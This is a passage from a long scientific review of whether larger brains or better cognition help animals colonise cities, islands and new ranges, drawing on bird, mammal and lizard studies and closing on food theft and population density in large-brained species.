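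None of this refutes the results for birds and mammals, because a correlation can hold within every group and vanish or reverse when the groups are combined. Suppose people release two insect species and two bird species. The smaller-brained insect establishes in 50% of releases and the larger-brained one in 60%. The birds have much bigger brains but breed more slowly, and the smaller-brained bird establishes in 40% of releases and the larger-brained one in 50%. The larger-brained species does better in both groups, but insects average 55% and birds 45%, so comparing the groups would make large brains look like a handicap.

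Birds share a body plan and much else, so a modest advantage from cognition can be detectable among them even if it is far too small to matter next to the differences between a bird and an ant. The bird results give reason to expect a large-brained bird to do better than a similar bird with a smaller brain, but they don't support the broader claim that anything with more cognitive capacity will expand further.

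## Colonists of cities and islands

People chose many of the birds and mammals in the introduction record, which could have biased the results. Animals that move into cities or reach remote islands by themselves mostly avoid this problem. Biologists can also compare a city's species with those in the surrounding countryside to see which ones had the chance to move in and did not, a comparison rarely possible for natural colonists. On islands, failed colonists left no record. The survivors have also lived there long enough for their brains to evolve, so a study of island birds has to determine whether their large brains evolved before or after they arrived.

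### Birds in European cities

Maklakov, Immler and colleagues (2011), in *Brains and the city*, compared 82 species of perching birds around 12 French and Swiss cities. They counted a species as urban if it bred in the centre of at least one city (38 species), and as an urban avoider if it bred nearby but in none of the centres (44 species). The urban species had larger brains for their body mass, and families with larger brains contributed more urban species. Ten of the 22 families had only one species in the sample, which weakens the family result.

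The coefficient for brain size (534) is too large to take literally, as it was in the New Zealand study of introduced birds. It implies that a brain 1% heavier, at the same body mass, would multiply the odds of being urban by about 200, so only the direction of the result is informative.

Dale, Lifjeld and Rowe (2015) reached a different conclusion in *Commonness and ecology, but not bigger brains, predict urban living in birds*. They surveyed 93 parks, cemeteries and other green spaces in Oslo, and measured how urban each of 90 land bird species was by the share of these sites where it occurred. They also recorded how often each species occurred at 176 forest and farmland sites outside the city.

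Birds that were common outside Oslo tended to be common inside it too (partial correlation 0.81). Farmland birds did better in the city than forest birds, and ground nesters did worse than birds that nest in holes or high in trees. Relative brain size made no significant difference. The same was true in published data from six other European cities, where the median correlation with brain size across 14 comparisons was −0.05. Several species from large-brained families, including the jay, the nutcracker and the raven, were widespread around Oslo but rare or absent in the city.

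### How the choice of birds and measures matters

Dale and colleagues reexamined the French and Swiss data and found that the urban species were already far more numerous, with a median national population of 1,375,000, compared with 45,000 for the species that avoided cities.

A rule that counts a species as urban if it breeds in any of 12 city centres favours widespread species. Suppose two species each have a 20% chance of breeding in the centre of any city they live near. One lives near all 12 cities, and the other near only two. If these chances are independent, the first has a 93% chance of counting as urban and the second has a 36% chance, although they are equally good at living in cities.

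This could produce a link with brain size if large-brained birds are more common in the countryside. Dale and colleagues suggest that they might be, perhaps because they eat a wider range of foods. Brain size would then help birds get into cities only by making them common in the countryside first, and a model that includes commonness would hide this indirect benefit.

Commonness doesn't fully explain the disagreement. In Oslo, Dale and colleagues found no link with brain size even when they left commonness and ecology out of the model (correlation −0.09, 95% interval −0.28 to 0.12). The choice of birds may matter more. Maklakov and colleagues studied only perching birds, whereas the Oslo study covered land birds in general, including pigeons and swifts, which have small brains but do well in cities.

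Where a bird lives within a city also matters, since a woodland bird can live in a large park without ever coping with streets and buildings. But this doesn't seem to explain the Oslo result, because a larger brain gave no advantage at the 22 inner-city sites either.

*Brain Size and Life History Interact to Predict Urban Tolerance in Birds* (Sayol, Sol and Pigot, 2020) lists eight earlier studies, including the two above. Three found that large-brained or innovative birds were more urban, five found no significant effect, and none found the reverse. Three positive results out of eight would be surprising if brain size made no difference, but positive results are easier to publish.

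A ninth study, of 27 bird species in the Argentine city of Bahía Blanca, also found a link. *Inter-Individual Variability in Fear of Humans and Relative Brain Size* (Carrete and Tella, 2011) measured fear by how close a bird lets a person come before it flies away. Both a species' relative brain size and the variation in fear among its individuals were related to whether it had moved into newly built-up areas. Willingness to live near people, which isn't the same as problem-solving ability, may therefore be part of what gets a bird into a city.

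### Two ways to live in a city

Sayol, Sol and Pigot tried to resolve the disagreement with a much larger sample of 629 bird species in 27 cities worldwide. They measured success as the logarithm of a species' abundance in the city minus the logarithm of its abundance in nearby wild habitat. A species with 40 pairs per square kilometre in the city and 400 outside therefore scores lower than one with 20 in the city and 2 outside, although the first is twice as common in the city.

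On its own, relative brain size predicted this index (coefficient 0.45, 95% interval 0.12 to 0.82). If the researchers used natural logarithms, a species one standard deviation above average in relative brain size would have a ratio of city to wild abundance about 1.6 times that of an average species.

The next model also included brood value, which is high for birds with few breeding attempts in a lifetime. Brain size no longer had a significant effect for a species with an average brood value, but its coefficient rose by 0.27 for each standard deviation increase in brood value. Larger-brained species did better in cities if they had few breeding attempts. A large brain gave no advantage to birds with many attempts, and small-brained species among them could do well.

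The proposed explanation is that a bird can cope with city life either by adjusting its behaviour or by spreading its risks over many breeding attempts. When a bird with few attempts loses a nest to a cat or a building site, it loses a larger share of its chances to breed, and a large brain may help it avoid such losses. Cities could then suit both small-brained pigeons and large-brained crows, and a study's result would depend on how many birds of each kind it included.

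This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is not strong. The researchers tested whether the effect of brain size depended on brood value, breadth of habitat or migration. The p-value for brood value was 0.028, which would not be significant after a strict correction for three tests. In its favour, the result held after they accounted for introduced species, which are common in cities and which people did choose.

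The results for introduced birds differ somewhat. Vall-llosera's model of introductions included brood value, and brain size still predicted establishment. The two traits may combine differently in cities, or the difference may be due to chance.

City birds do not, on average, have larger brains for their body size than birds in wild habitats, even if large-brained species do tend to gain from cities. When Sayol, Sol and Pigot weighted each species by its abundance, average relative brain size was −0.25 in cities and −0.07 in wild habitats, with much overlap. In such an average, a few very numerous small-brained species can outweigh many successful large-brained ones.

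### Recent studies of city birds

The largest recent studies of city birds did not test brain size, so they have not settled the matter. Fanelli, Bonier and Martin (2026), in *Ecological and life history traits predict urban tolerance in North American birds*, studied 431 species using abundance maps based on birdwatchers' records and satellite data on night-time light. Species with longer lives, smaller bodies and larger breeding ranges were more tolerant of cities. Large-brained birds tend to live longer, so some of the apparent advantage of a long life could be due to brain size, or vice versa. A larger 2026 analysis, *Global relationships between body size and urban affinity*, covered more than 30,000 species of plants and animals and linked larger bodies to city living in only some families of animals.

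Fanelli and colleagues attribute the conflicting results on city birds partly to the different ways researchers measure urban tolerance. In *Life history and nesting traits reflect urban tolerance in coastal birds*, Jennings, Garrison and Francis (2025) compared three published indexes of how urban each species is, using the 180 species that all three covered, and found only moderate to weak correlations. When indexes differ on which birds are urban, there is little reason to expect the same result from each on whether urban birds have large brains. Jennings and colleagues also found that coastal birds with more lifetime breeding attempts were more tolerant of cities, which fits the idea that spreading risk across breeding attempts helps.

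### Mammals in cities

In *One strategy does not fit all* (2018), Santini, González‐Suárez and colleagues searched the literature and found 190 mammal species that regularly use towns and cities. They classed 105 as dwellers (which breed and feed in the city), 39 as visitors (which use the city but also rely on natural habitat nearby) and 46 as both. They analysed each order of mammals separately, and compared urban species only with non-urban ones from the same parts of the world.

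Santini and colleagues found that city living was associated with larger litters in every order they tested, although the estimate for insect-eaters was very uncertain. They also found larger brains among visiting carnivores, bats and primates, and among resident primates and rodents, but most of these estimates were small compared with their standard errors. The effect of brain size was clearly above zero only for visiting carnivores, and even for them the best-fitting model did not include it. For resident carnivores, no well-supported model included brain size.

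Santini and colleagues suggest, perhaps correctly, that visitors need more flexible behaviour because they keep moving between two very different habitats. A carnivore that feeds from city bins at night and returns to the woods gains food without establishing an urban population. Cognition might therefore help mammals use a city's resources more than it helps them settle there, though one order of mammals is not much evidence for a general claim.

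### Island birds

*Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* compared 110 bird species that live only on oceanic islands with 1,821 other species. Oceanic islands have never been joined to a continent, so the birds' ancestors had to cross the sea. Island species had larger brains for their body size than their closest mainland relatives. The difference was 0.040 in log brain size, or about 4% if the logarithms are natural and about 10% if they are base-10.

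Large-brained birds may be better at colonising islands. To test this, the researchers had to estimate the brain sizes of extinct ancestors. They placed living species on an evolutionary tree and worked backward, estimating at each branching point how large the ancestor's brain was for its body and whether it lived on an island. If several mainland pigeons have average brains and their one island relative has a large brain, the researchers would infer that their common ancestor had an average brain and that the increase happened on the island branch.

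By this method, the ancestors of island colonists had almost the same relative brain size as the ancestors of species that stayed on the mainland (difference 0.019, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.065). Species descended from colonists had larger brains than their mainland ancestors (difference 0.059, interval −0.003 to 0.12). The researchers concluded that island birds mostly evolved their larger brains after they arrived.

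This is the best reading of the evidence, but the order of events is less certain than the fact that island birds have larger brains. The interval for the increase after arrival just includes zero. The reported p-value of 0.031 looks stronger, probably because it is one-sided. The interval for the difference before arrival is wide enough to include an advantage as large as the estimated increase after arrival. If a mainland population evolved large brains shortly before some of its members reached an island, and then died out on the mainland, the method would wrongly attribute the increase to the island.

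An earlier study of 40 species of crows and ravens found that relative brain size did not predict which ones had reached islands. This agrees with the evidence from reconstructed ancestors, but the test is weak because a sample this small could easily miss a modest effect. All the species also have large brains, as the introduced parrots do, so they may all be clever enough to reach islands.

### Why brains might grow on islands

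A bird on a remote island can't easily leave when food runs short, so it may gain more from finding new ways to feed. In drought years on the Galápagos, when insects retreat from leaves into crevices, woodpecker finches use tools to get the insects out. The island study tested this idea with path analysis. The best-supported model included greater variation between years on islands, slower development of the young and a remaining direct effect of living on an island.

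Along these routes, variation between years contributes 0.449 × 0.034, or about 0.015, and slower development 0.322 × 0.155, or about 0.050. The direct effect is 0.104, about 60% of the total, so most of the link between islands and larger brains remains unexplained. The unpredictable food supply central to the cognitive buffer hypothesis accounts for only about a tenth of the link.

Islands don't enlarge brains in every kind of animal. Gavriilidi, De Meester and colleagues (2022), in *How to behave when marooned*, reviewed comparisons of island and mainland animals and described the evidence on cognition as circumstantial and very mixed. Madagascar's extinct dwarf hippos and the Balearic Islands' extinct cave goats had unusually small brains even for their small bodies. The usual explanation for the hippos is poor food, because a smaller brain saves energy where there is little to eat. Two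 analyses of one Mediterranean dwarf elephant give opposite results on whether its relative brain size fell or rose.

Island life may also change how willing animals are to explore. Gavriilidi and colleagues cite a comparison of 61 parrot species in which island species explored unfamiliar objects sooner and for longer than mainland species. The proposed reasons are that islands have fewer predators and a greater risk of food shortages. Willingness to explore is closer to drive than to ability, and it may also have changed after the birds arrived.

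### Which came first

Suppose storms carry ten of twenty similar bird species to islands by chance. Over the next million years, the island species evolve larger brains and the other ten do not. A biologist who then compares all twenty species will find a perfect association between brain size and living on islands, although brain size did not affect which species got there.

This problem, reverse causation, is more serious for older expansions. For introductions, the order is usually clear because the species already had its brain size when people released it. Most city colonisations are also recent, and researchers use one average brain size for each species. City life has had little time to change those averages, which is why Santini and colleagues describe cities as a filter on existing traits. But the ancestors of island birds may have arrived millions of years ago, so the brains of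 living species are a poor guide to those of the original colonists.

*Behavioral flexibility* describes a possible feedback loop in which natural selection favours larger brains more strongly in species that gain more from flexible behaviour, and larger brains may in turn make behaviour more flexible. A modest advantage in entering new places could then grow as a species keeps meeting new problems there. A comparison of living species would not separate the original advantage from its later growth.

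Selection of this kind may already be happening around people. Møller and Erritzøe (2017), in *Brain size in birds is related to traffic accidents*, examined 3,521 birds of 251 species brought to a taxidermist. Those killed by traffic had relatively smaller brains than the others, but their hearts, livers and lungs were no smaller. If brain size is partly inherited, traffic deaths could slowly select for larger brains. Zink and Buchanan (2025) re-analysed the data and found only a subtle tendency for birds killed by traffic to have smaller brains, which was absent in owls, hawks, garden birds and migrants. They also questioned how the original study measured brain mass.

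City life could equally favour smaller brains, because food is often easy to find and there may be fewer predators. *Adaptation in the Alleyways*, a study of urban coyotes, cites research which found that red foxes in London tended to have smaller braincases than rural foxes. But the urban and rural samples were not cleanly separated, so it isn't certain that the city caused the difference.

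## Expanding species whose cognition was tested directly

Brain size and innovation records are only indirect evidence of how well an animal learns. A more direct test is to give the same problem to a species that has spread and one that has not. Few biologists have done this, their results are mixed, and a high score can reflect motivation as well as cognition.

### The 2020 review

Szabo and colleagues searched three databases for research on cognition in invasive animals. They found only 17 comparative studies among more than 3,800 titles and the references those led to. Six of the studies relied on brain size, and the other 11 tested crabs, crayfish, flies, lizards, birds and squirrels.

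The invader did better in most of these tests, though often with complications. For example, Hazlett and colleagues exposed crayfish to the smell of goldfish, which they do not naturally avoid, together with the smell of a crushed crayfish. After two hours of exposure, an invasive North American species avoided the goldfish smell for about four weeks, while its native competitor avoided it for only one. After 24 hours, both species avoided it for about four weeks.

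Griffin and Diquelou found that the common myna, an invasive species, opened food containers faster than the noisy miner, a native Australian bird. But noisy miners also compete successfully, as large groups of them drive out smaller birds. When researchers offered one of the containers to seven species of wild birds in Australia, native Australian ravens solved it best, followed by introduced mynas and starlings. Mynas that touched the container more were more likely to open it, so their results partly reflect motivation.

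Szabo and colleagues conclude that nobody had yet shown a direct link between cognition, its effect on survival and reproduction, and invasion success. Many of the tests also used established invaders, which may have become better learners after they arrived.

### What comparing two species can show

When researchers compare two species, the one that spread will score higher about half the time on a trait that has nothing to do with expansion. If they measure four unrelated traits, that species will score higher on at least one of them 94% of the time.

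Testing more animals from two species can establish that the species differ in learning, but not that the difference caused one of them to spread. To establish that, researchers need many pairs of species, as in the paired comparisons of introduced birds.

Comparing a single pair of species is more useful for ruling out explanations. If two species learn equally well and only one has spread, that level of learning ability is not enough for a species to spread, though it could still be necessary.

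### Great-tailed grackles at the edge of their range

The great-tailed grackle is a social bird that eats insects, crops and café scraps. Its northern limit has moved from Texas to Nebraska, mostly without direct human help, so biologists don't class it as invasive. *Implementing a rapid geographic range expansion* (Logan, McCune and colleagues, 2023) compared two populations. Grackles have bred in Tempe, Arizona, since about 1951 (12 generations) and around Woodland, California, near the northern edge of the range, since 2004 (three generations). If living in a new place requires flexibility, the Woodland birds should be more flexible, because they have had less time to learn about or adapt to their surroundings.

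The researchers caught wild birds and tested them in aviaries. In the reversal-learning task, they put food in one of two tubes, a light grey one and a dark grey one. Once a bird chose the colour with food in 17 of 20 trials, they moved the food to the other colour and counted how many trials the bird took to switch. In the puzzle-box task, the bird could get food out of a log by pulling a drawer or by pushing, lifting or swinging a door.

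The researchers measured exploration by timing how long each bird took to approach a tent placed in its aviary, well away from its food. They measured persistence as the share of offered trials in which the bird took part.

| Trait | Measure | Birds (Woodland, Tempe) | Woodland average | Tempe average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Trials needed to switch colours | 19, 20 | 73 | 74 |
| Innovation | Ways of opening the log, out of four | 23, 12 | 3.0 | 3.25 |
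| Exploration | Seconds before approaching the tent | 32, 19 | 1,900 | 1,641 |
| Persistence | Share of trials the bird joined | 25, 20 | 78% | 76% |

The populations did not clearly differ in average flexibility, innovation or exploration. The samples were too small to rule out moderate differences in innovation or exploration. For exploration, the study could reliably detect only a difference of more than about 800 seconds, and many birds never approached the tent.

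Logan and colleagues reported that the Woodland birds were more persistent, and Max Planck Society's *Behavior is the secret to success for a range expansion* presents this as the standout finding. But the difference was only two percentage points, or one extra trial in fifty. The researchers had calculated that they could reliably detect only differences of ten points or more, and they estimated a 63% chance that this one is real.

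There is little reason to believe that persistence was higher at the edge. The model pooled the trials, so birds with more trials counted for more. Averaging the published figures bird by bird reverses the result, with the Woodland birds, at the edge, joining 72% of their trials and the Tempe birds 80%. Eight of the Tempe birds had received extra training in an earlier experiment, but the other Tempe birds still averaged 76%.

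The other reported difference was that Woodland birds varied more in their learning rate, an estimate of how much each choice changed a bird's preference. The extra variation seems to come from a single bird with a very high estimated rate. A varied population might include a few very flexible birds whose discoveries the others could copy, but this bird is a poor example because it took 100 trials to switch colours, longer than average.

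Flexibility may still have helped the grackles spread, despite these results. Both populations live in areas the species colonised recently, and a planned third site in Central America fell through. Great-tailed grackles everywhere may already have been flexible enough to spread. They needed 74 trials on average to switch their preference from one colour to another, compared with 168 for pigeons and 191 for California scrub jays in other studies, though great and blue tits needed only 59.

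Other expanding species also differ in which behaviours are more common at the edge of their range. Common mynas there are more innovative and less wary of new foods, and house sparrows are quicker to eat them. Bank voles at the edge are more cautious, and one invasive spider is less bold and less exploratory at its newer sites. Perhaps the temperament that helps depends on whether a new place mainly has unfamiliar food or unfamiliar dangers.

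### The boat-tailed grackle

The boat-tailed grackle is the great-tailed grackle's closest relative. It eats similar foods and also lives around people, but it has stayed mainly on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts and in Florida. If flexibility explains why only one of the two has spread widely, boat-tailed grackles should be less flexible.

The researchers planned to give boat-tailed grackles the same tests, but the birds coped badly with captivity, and two of the six in the aviaries died. Only two completed the reversal task, in 35 and 79 trials, well within the range of their relatives. Boat-tailed grackles also seemed less innovative and less persistent than great-tailed grackles, but these comparisons included only four and five boat-tailed grackles, so they do little more than justify further study.

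For *Behavioral flexibility is similar in two closely related species*, Logan, McCune and colleagues (2025) watched 76 great-tailed grackles and eight boat-tailed grackles in the wild and counted how often each bird switched from one type of food to another. They had found earlier that great-tailed grackles that were faster at reversal learning also switched foods more often.

The two species did not clearly differ in how often they switched foods. Boat-tailed grackles switched about 1.4 more times an hour than the Arizona great-tailed grackles, but the interval around that estimate includes zero. Food switching is an imperfect measure of flexibility because it depends on what food is nearby. The observers started watching boat-tailed grackles only when the birds were already foraging, but could start watching great-tailed grackles at any time. This could have made the great-tailed grackles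 look less flexible than they are.

Still, the result counts against the idea that flexibility alone makes a bird species spread. In a statement from UC Santa Barbara, Logan suggests that both species needed flexibility when people altered their habitats, and may still rely on it in those habitats. A species may need different things to live alongside people than to move into new regions.

### Whether the grackles' habitat grew

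A species can also spread because the kind of place it already uses becomes more common. Summers, Lukas and colleagues (2023) tested this for both grackles in *The role of climate change and niche shifts in divergent range dynamics*, using birdwatchers' records from 1970–1979 and 2010–2019. For each period, they modelled which climates and types of land each species used, then used the model to map suitable habitat in 1979 and 2019.

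The boat-tailed grackle's range changed modestly, which is consistent with the changes in its habitat. The model based on recent records estimates that its suitable area grew from about 111,000 to 163,000 square kilometres, including new areas at the northern edge that climate change probably made suitable. The species continued to use warm, wet places, mostly near the coast.

Habitat change alone does not explain the great-tailed grackle's spread. The model based on its habitat use in the 1970s predicts that its suitable area would have shrunk slightly, from about 198,000 to 181,000 square kilometres. But the birds moved into drier places, farther from fresh water, and into a wider range of urban areas. Judged by the places they use now, their suitable area grew from about 323,000 to 548,000 square kilometres, so they probably benefited from environmental change as well as from using new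 kinds of places.

Summers and colleagues note that this shift is what we would expect of a flexible species. But the maps show only that the birds' habitat changed, and nesting needs could also explain why. Great-tailed grackles breed readily in city parks and farmland, while boat-tailed grackles may need coastal marshes or isolated groves near water. Great-tailed grackles could therefore have spread further because they can nest in more kinds of places, even if they are no better at learning.

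### Grey and red squirrels

Grey squirrels, brought from North America to Britain in the 19th century, have since replaced native red squirrels across most of the country. *A battle of wits?* (Chow, Lurz and Lea, 2018) reported how the two species handled an easy food puzzle and a hard one.

The easy puzzle was a box with four hinged lids, each covering a hazelnut. All 14 grey and 18 red squirrels eventually opened a lid, but 13 greys (93%) succeeded on their first visit, compared with nine reds (50%). The hard puzzle was a transparent box with levers running through it, some of which held nuts. To make a nut drop, a squirrel had to push the end of the lever nearest the nut or pull the far end, the opposite of what seems natural. Twenty of 22 greys (91%) eventually solved it, compared with 13 of 21 reds (62%).

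Yet the reds that kept solving the hard puzzle became faster at it than the greys, and they switched tactics more often after a failed attempt. This comparison includes only the squirrels that succeeded 40 times, half of the greys and a third of the reds, so it may compare the best reds with a less select group of greys. The greys had the higher success rate, but the results don't show that they were more flexible in how they tried to solve the puzzle.

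Persistence could explain part of the gap. Chow and colleagues found no difference in persistence between the species on the hard puzzle, but they measured it as attempts per second, which doesn't capture how soon an animal gives up. On their first visit, the red squirrels that failed the hard puzzle spent less time working on it than the grey squirrels that solved it. Some of the red squirrels might have succeeded if they had stayed longer.

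The greys also came from a different place, a university campus in Exeter and nearby woods, about 550 km from the reds on the Scottish island of Arran. Chow and colleagues had little choice but to use separate sites, because reds usually decline once greys arrive, and they matched the sites for climate, vegetation, predators and human activity as well as they could. But with only one population of each species, any local difference, such as how used the animals were to people's belongings, would look like a difference between species.

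Grey squirrels may be better problem-solvers than reds, but they also have other advantages. They are larger, and they spread squirrelpox, a virus that can quickly reduce red squirrel numbers. Where the two live together, reds spend less time foraging, eat less energy-rich food and raise fewer young. Chow and colleagues reasonably suggest that problem-solving also contributes, but we can't tell from their experiment how much it matters, or whether greys arrived in Britain with this ability or evolved it there. Testing greys in North America would help answer the second question.

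### Two Australian skinks

The delicate skink and the common garden skink are a better-matched pair. Both are small, insect-eating lizards that live in the same suburbs of south-eastern Australia. Inspectors have found both in cargo entering New Zealand, but only the delicate skink has established populations overseas, including in New Zealand and Hawaii. Clutch size is unlikely to explain this difference, since both species lay about three eggs at a time.

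Bezzina, Amiel and Shine (2014), in *Does Invasion Success Reflect Superior Cognitive Ability?*, compared a skink species that has spread with one that has not, the garden skink. They put 16 lizards of each species through a Y-shaped maze once a day for 15 days, with a cricket always in the same arm for each lizard. Both species got faster at reaching the cricket over the 15 days, but the garden skink was faster throughout.

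The lizards got faster without learning. They were no more likely to turn towards the cricket on the last day than on the first, and got faster only because they spent less time frozen still. The invasive delicate skinks were slower because they froze more. Once Bezzina and colleagues allowed for time spent immobile, the two species did not differ significantly in speed. If the researchers had recorded only how long the lizards took, they might have concluded that the invader was the slower learner.

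Since neither species learned the maze, the experiment couldn't show which learns better. A 2025 study, *Cognitive processes are robust to early environmental conditions in two lizard species*, used a task that both species could learn and found that they learned it at similar rates. Neither experiment suggests that the delicate skink spread because it learns faster, though two tasks cover only a small part of what a lizard might need to learn.

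Temperament is a more promising explanation. Chapple, Simmonds and Wong (2011), in *Know when to run, know when to hide*, found that delicate skinks explored more than garden skinks and were better at finding new areas and places to bask. They also hid more, which could trap them in cargo more often and make inspectors less likely to spot them. If so, delicate skinks may have reached new places undetected more often, and their success would partly reflect these additional introductions.

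The delicate skink explores readily but also hides and freezes, so calling it bold is too simple. Monash University's *Space invaders* describes a later project that measured the behaviour of 520 delicate skinks from 14 populations across the Pacific, and suggests that the species may invade well because it is extroverted. Comparing these populations can show whether invasion favours certain temperaments, but cannot explain why the garden skink has failed to establish overseas.

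### Testing animals before release

Szabo and colleagues propose measuring animals' cognition before releasing populations of them on small islands, to get around the limits of these comparisons. Biologists could then see whether good learners survive and breed better, and could rule out that the new environment had made them good learners. Using groups of equal size on similar islands would also reduce the influence of differences in habitat and introduction effort.

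Researchers would still have to measure temperament separately from learning ability. In delicate skinks, more active and exploratory individuals make more errors when learning, so the lizards most likely to find food on a new island may not be the best learners.

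## Food theft, population density and extinction risk in large-brained species

A species can gain resources where it already lives by taking food from other animals or by becoming more numerous. Large-brained birds are more likely than others to steal food. But large-brained mammals tend to live at lower densities than small-brained mammals of the same body size, and their slow breeding may put them at greater risk of extinction.

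### Birds that steal food

Ornithologists have seen about 2% of bird species steal food from other species. In *Foraging innovations and kleptoparasitism in birds*, Morand-Ferron (2007) collected 856 published reports of such thefts, by 197 species in 33 families, to find out what these birds have in common. She counted only successful thefts that the observer saw in full, which excluded raids on hidden food stores.

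Working with Sol and Lefebvre, she tested several explanations for why some birds steal food. Thieves might be large birds that can intimidate their victims, or large-brained birds that are good at choosing victims and timing attacks. They might be predators of fish, mice and other vertebrates, which are worth stealing because they are rich in energy and take a long time to handle. Or they might have more opportunities to steal, because they feed in mixed flocks or live in open country where they can see what other birds have caught.

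The model predicted whether a family contains at least one species known to steal. It accounted for how closely the families are related and for the number of species in each, since a family with more species is more likely to include one that steals. When the researchers tested each factor separately, stealing was more common in families with larger relative brain size, larger bodies and a diet of vertebrates. Innovation rate just missed significance (p = 0.064), while habitat and mixed flocks made no clear difference. When they tested the factors together, only relative brain size (p = 0.002) and diet (p = 0.021) remained significant.

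The researchers checked two other explanations for the link between food theft and brain size. Birds whose chicks hatch helpless tend to have larger brains as adults, but allowing for this barely changed the result. Stealing in mid-air takes agility, so they also tested whether thieves have a more folded cerebellum, a brain region that helps control movement. They found no sign of this, though they had data for only 37 families.

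The most direct evidence is that thieving birds had larger brains relative to their body size than the birds they robbed (p = 0.035), but were not significantly heavier (p = 0.71). For example, gulls rob lapwings and golden plovers of earthworms, but ornithologists have not seen the reverse. Powell's *Winged Pirates* reports that most records involve a smaller bird stealing from a larger one.

This makes it unlikely that birds steal mainly by being bigger than their victims. It doesn't rule out aggression, because the researchers used body size as a stand-in for aggression, and a small bird can be very aggressive.

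The link with brain size may also partly reflect research effort. If ornithologists spend more time watching large-brained families, they will see more thefts. Controlling for the number of species in each family removes only about half of the variation in research effort, because the two correlate at 0.70. Comparing thieves with their victims mostly avoids this problem, because both birds were being watched, but that comparison did not control for relatedness among the thieves. Some results also changed as the work developed. Sohn's *Thieves of a feather* describes the version published later that year, which linked stealing to open habitats. The link with brain size appeared in both versions.

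### Ability to steal and inclination to steal

Stealing seems to depend partly on learning. Young black-headed gulls are as big as adults and attack as fast and as forcefully, but they steal less successfully because they mistime more of their attacks. Some birds give false alarm calls and grab food while other birds look for a predator.

Birds that steal food aren't necessarily greedier than other birds. Even frigatebirds and skuas, which biologists regard as specialist thieves, get only part of their food by stealing, and only at certain times of year. Reports of birds stealing in new ways often come from times when food was short.

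Morand-Ferron's experiments on Carib grackles in Barbados suggest that food theft depends on how hard it is to steal. These birds dunk dry food in water to make it easier to swallow. They often let go of the food while dunking, so other grackles can take it. Of 25 marked birds, 22 both dunked and stole, and none only stole. When the researchers made dunking harder, a larger share of the group stole. When they made stealing harder, 15 birds stole less, seven stole more, and three never stole in either condition. The average change was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

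Almost all of these grackles could steal food, but they did it more when it was more rewarding. Stealing also became less rewarding as more birds did it, because thieves need other birds to bring food. This limits theft regardless of how much each bird wants to steal. Still, individuals differed consistently in how often they stole (the correlation between the two conditions was 0.84), so inclination probably matters as well as opportunity.

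### Breadth of diet

Large-brained species may also eat a wider variety of foods. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* reports that brain size predicted diet breadth in MacLean and colleagues' sample of 36 species, and that species with broader diets did better on tests of self-control. Social group size was not related to brain size in the sample.

It is unclear whether cognition broadens a species' diet or a varied diet favours the evolution of larger brains. Some large-brained species also specialise in food that is hard to find. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* notes that spider monkeys, which eat fruit available only briefly and unpredictably, have a larger relative brain size than howler monkeys, which eat leaves they can find almost anywhere.

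An animal that eats twenty kinds of food may eat no more in total than an animal that eats one. A broad diet gives an animal other foods to eat when one runs out, which may help it survive without increasing how much it eats.

### Population density

Large-brained species might live at higher densities if they are better at finding and using food, or at lower densities if a large brain requires more energy and slows breeding. González-Suárez, Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues (2021), in *The role of brain size on mammalian population densities*, tested these predictions in 656 species of non-flying land mammals, excluding introduced populations.

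A path analysis compared twelve possible sets of links between diet, body mass, brain mass and density. The best model, with 75% of the statistical support, included direct effects of both brain mass and body mass. Species with heavier brains lived at lower densities. So did species that ate more animals or more fruit, nectar and seeds. The path coefficient for body mass was −0.29 (95% interval −0.60 to 0.015), so a species one standard deviation heavier than average would have a density 0.29 standard deviations lower, if its brain mass and diet were the same.

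The researchers also ran a simpler regression using relative brain size and found a coefficient of −0.55 (standard error 0.263, p = 0.038). If brain mass and density were both in plain base-10 logarithms, a mammal with a brain twice as heavy as another of the same body mass would live at a density about 32% lower, with a wide 95% interval of 2% to 52% lower.

The University of Reading's *Survival of the thickest* (2020) illustrates the result with two primates that both weigh about 11 kg and eat the same diet. The Barbary macaque has a 95 g brain and lives at an average density of 36 animals per square kilometre. The siamang, a gibbon, has a 123 g brain and lives at an average density of 14.

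Brain size probably accounts for only a small part of this difference. The siamang's brain is about 30% heavier, so the regression predicts a density about 13% lower, or about 31 siamangs per square kilometre. That is more than twice the actual density. The two primates also live on different continents and differ in much besides their brains.

Diet can affect population density more than brain size does. An African elephant's brain weighs about 16 times as much as a tiger's, but elephants live at about four times the density of tigers, presumably because plants are far more plentiful than large prey.

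### Where the density result is weaker

In separate path analyses of each group, larger-brained primates and carnivores also lived at lower densities. The effect was unclear in rodents, ungulates and marsupials.

But in the simpler regression, brain size corrected for body size did not significantly predict population density in primates (coefficient −0.37, p = 0.29) or carnivores (0.12, p = 0.87). For carnivores, the path analysis supported a model with brain mass and another with body mass, but not one with both. The carnivore result may therefore show only that bigger carnivores live at lower densities.

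A similar concern about the overall result is that brain mass might predict density just because it is a more reliable measure of a species' size than body mass. An animal's body mass changes with the season and its condition, while its brain mass stays fairly constant. To check this, González-Suárez and colleagues added random errors of up to 5% to the data and repeated the analysis hundreds of times. With errors in both brain and body mass, the effect of brain mass was always negative, but it was significant in only 53% of the repeats. The added errors may also have been too small, since published body masses typically differ from the species' median by about 11%.

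There is decent evidence that large brains don't make mammals more abundant where they naturally live, and weaker evidence that large brains make them less abundant. González-Suárez and colleagues point out that large brains could still raise densities in new or changing places.

### What each animal needs and what the population takes

A sparser population doesn't necessarily take less in total, because each animal may need more. According to a long-standing but disputed rule in ecology, these two effects cancel out as body size increases. An animal 16 times as heavy as another uses about eight times as much energy (16 to the power of 0.75), but lives at about an eighth of the density. The two populations would then use the same amount of energy per square kilometre.

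Higher energy use per animal probably doesn't make up for the lower population density of larger-brained mammals. If doubling a mammal's relative brain size lowers its density by 32%, each animal would have to use 46% more energy for the population's total to stay the same. Doubling the brain is unlikely to raise its energy use that much. Inside Science reports that the human brain uses nearly 20% of the body's energy, and most mammals' brains use a smaller share. Even if a brain that used 20% of an animal's energy doubled in size and in energy use, the animal would need only 20% more energy, and its population would use about 18% less in total.

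So the energy used by brain tissue can't fully explain such a large drop in density. Slow breeding may contribute, since slow-breeding populations take longer to recover from losses.

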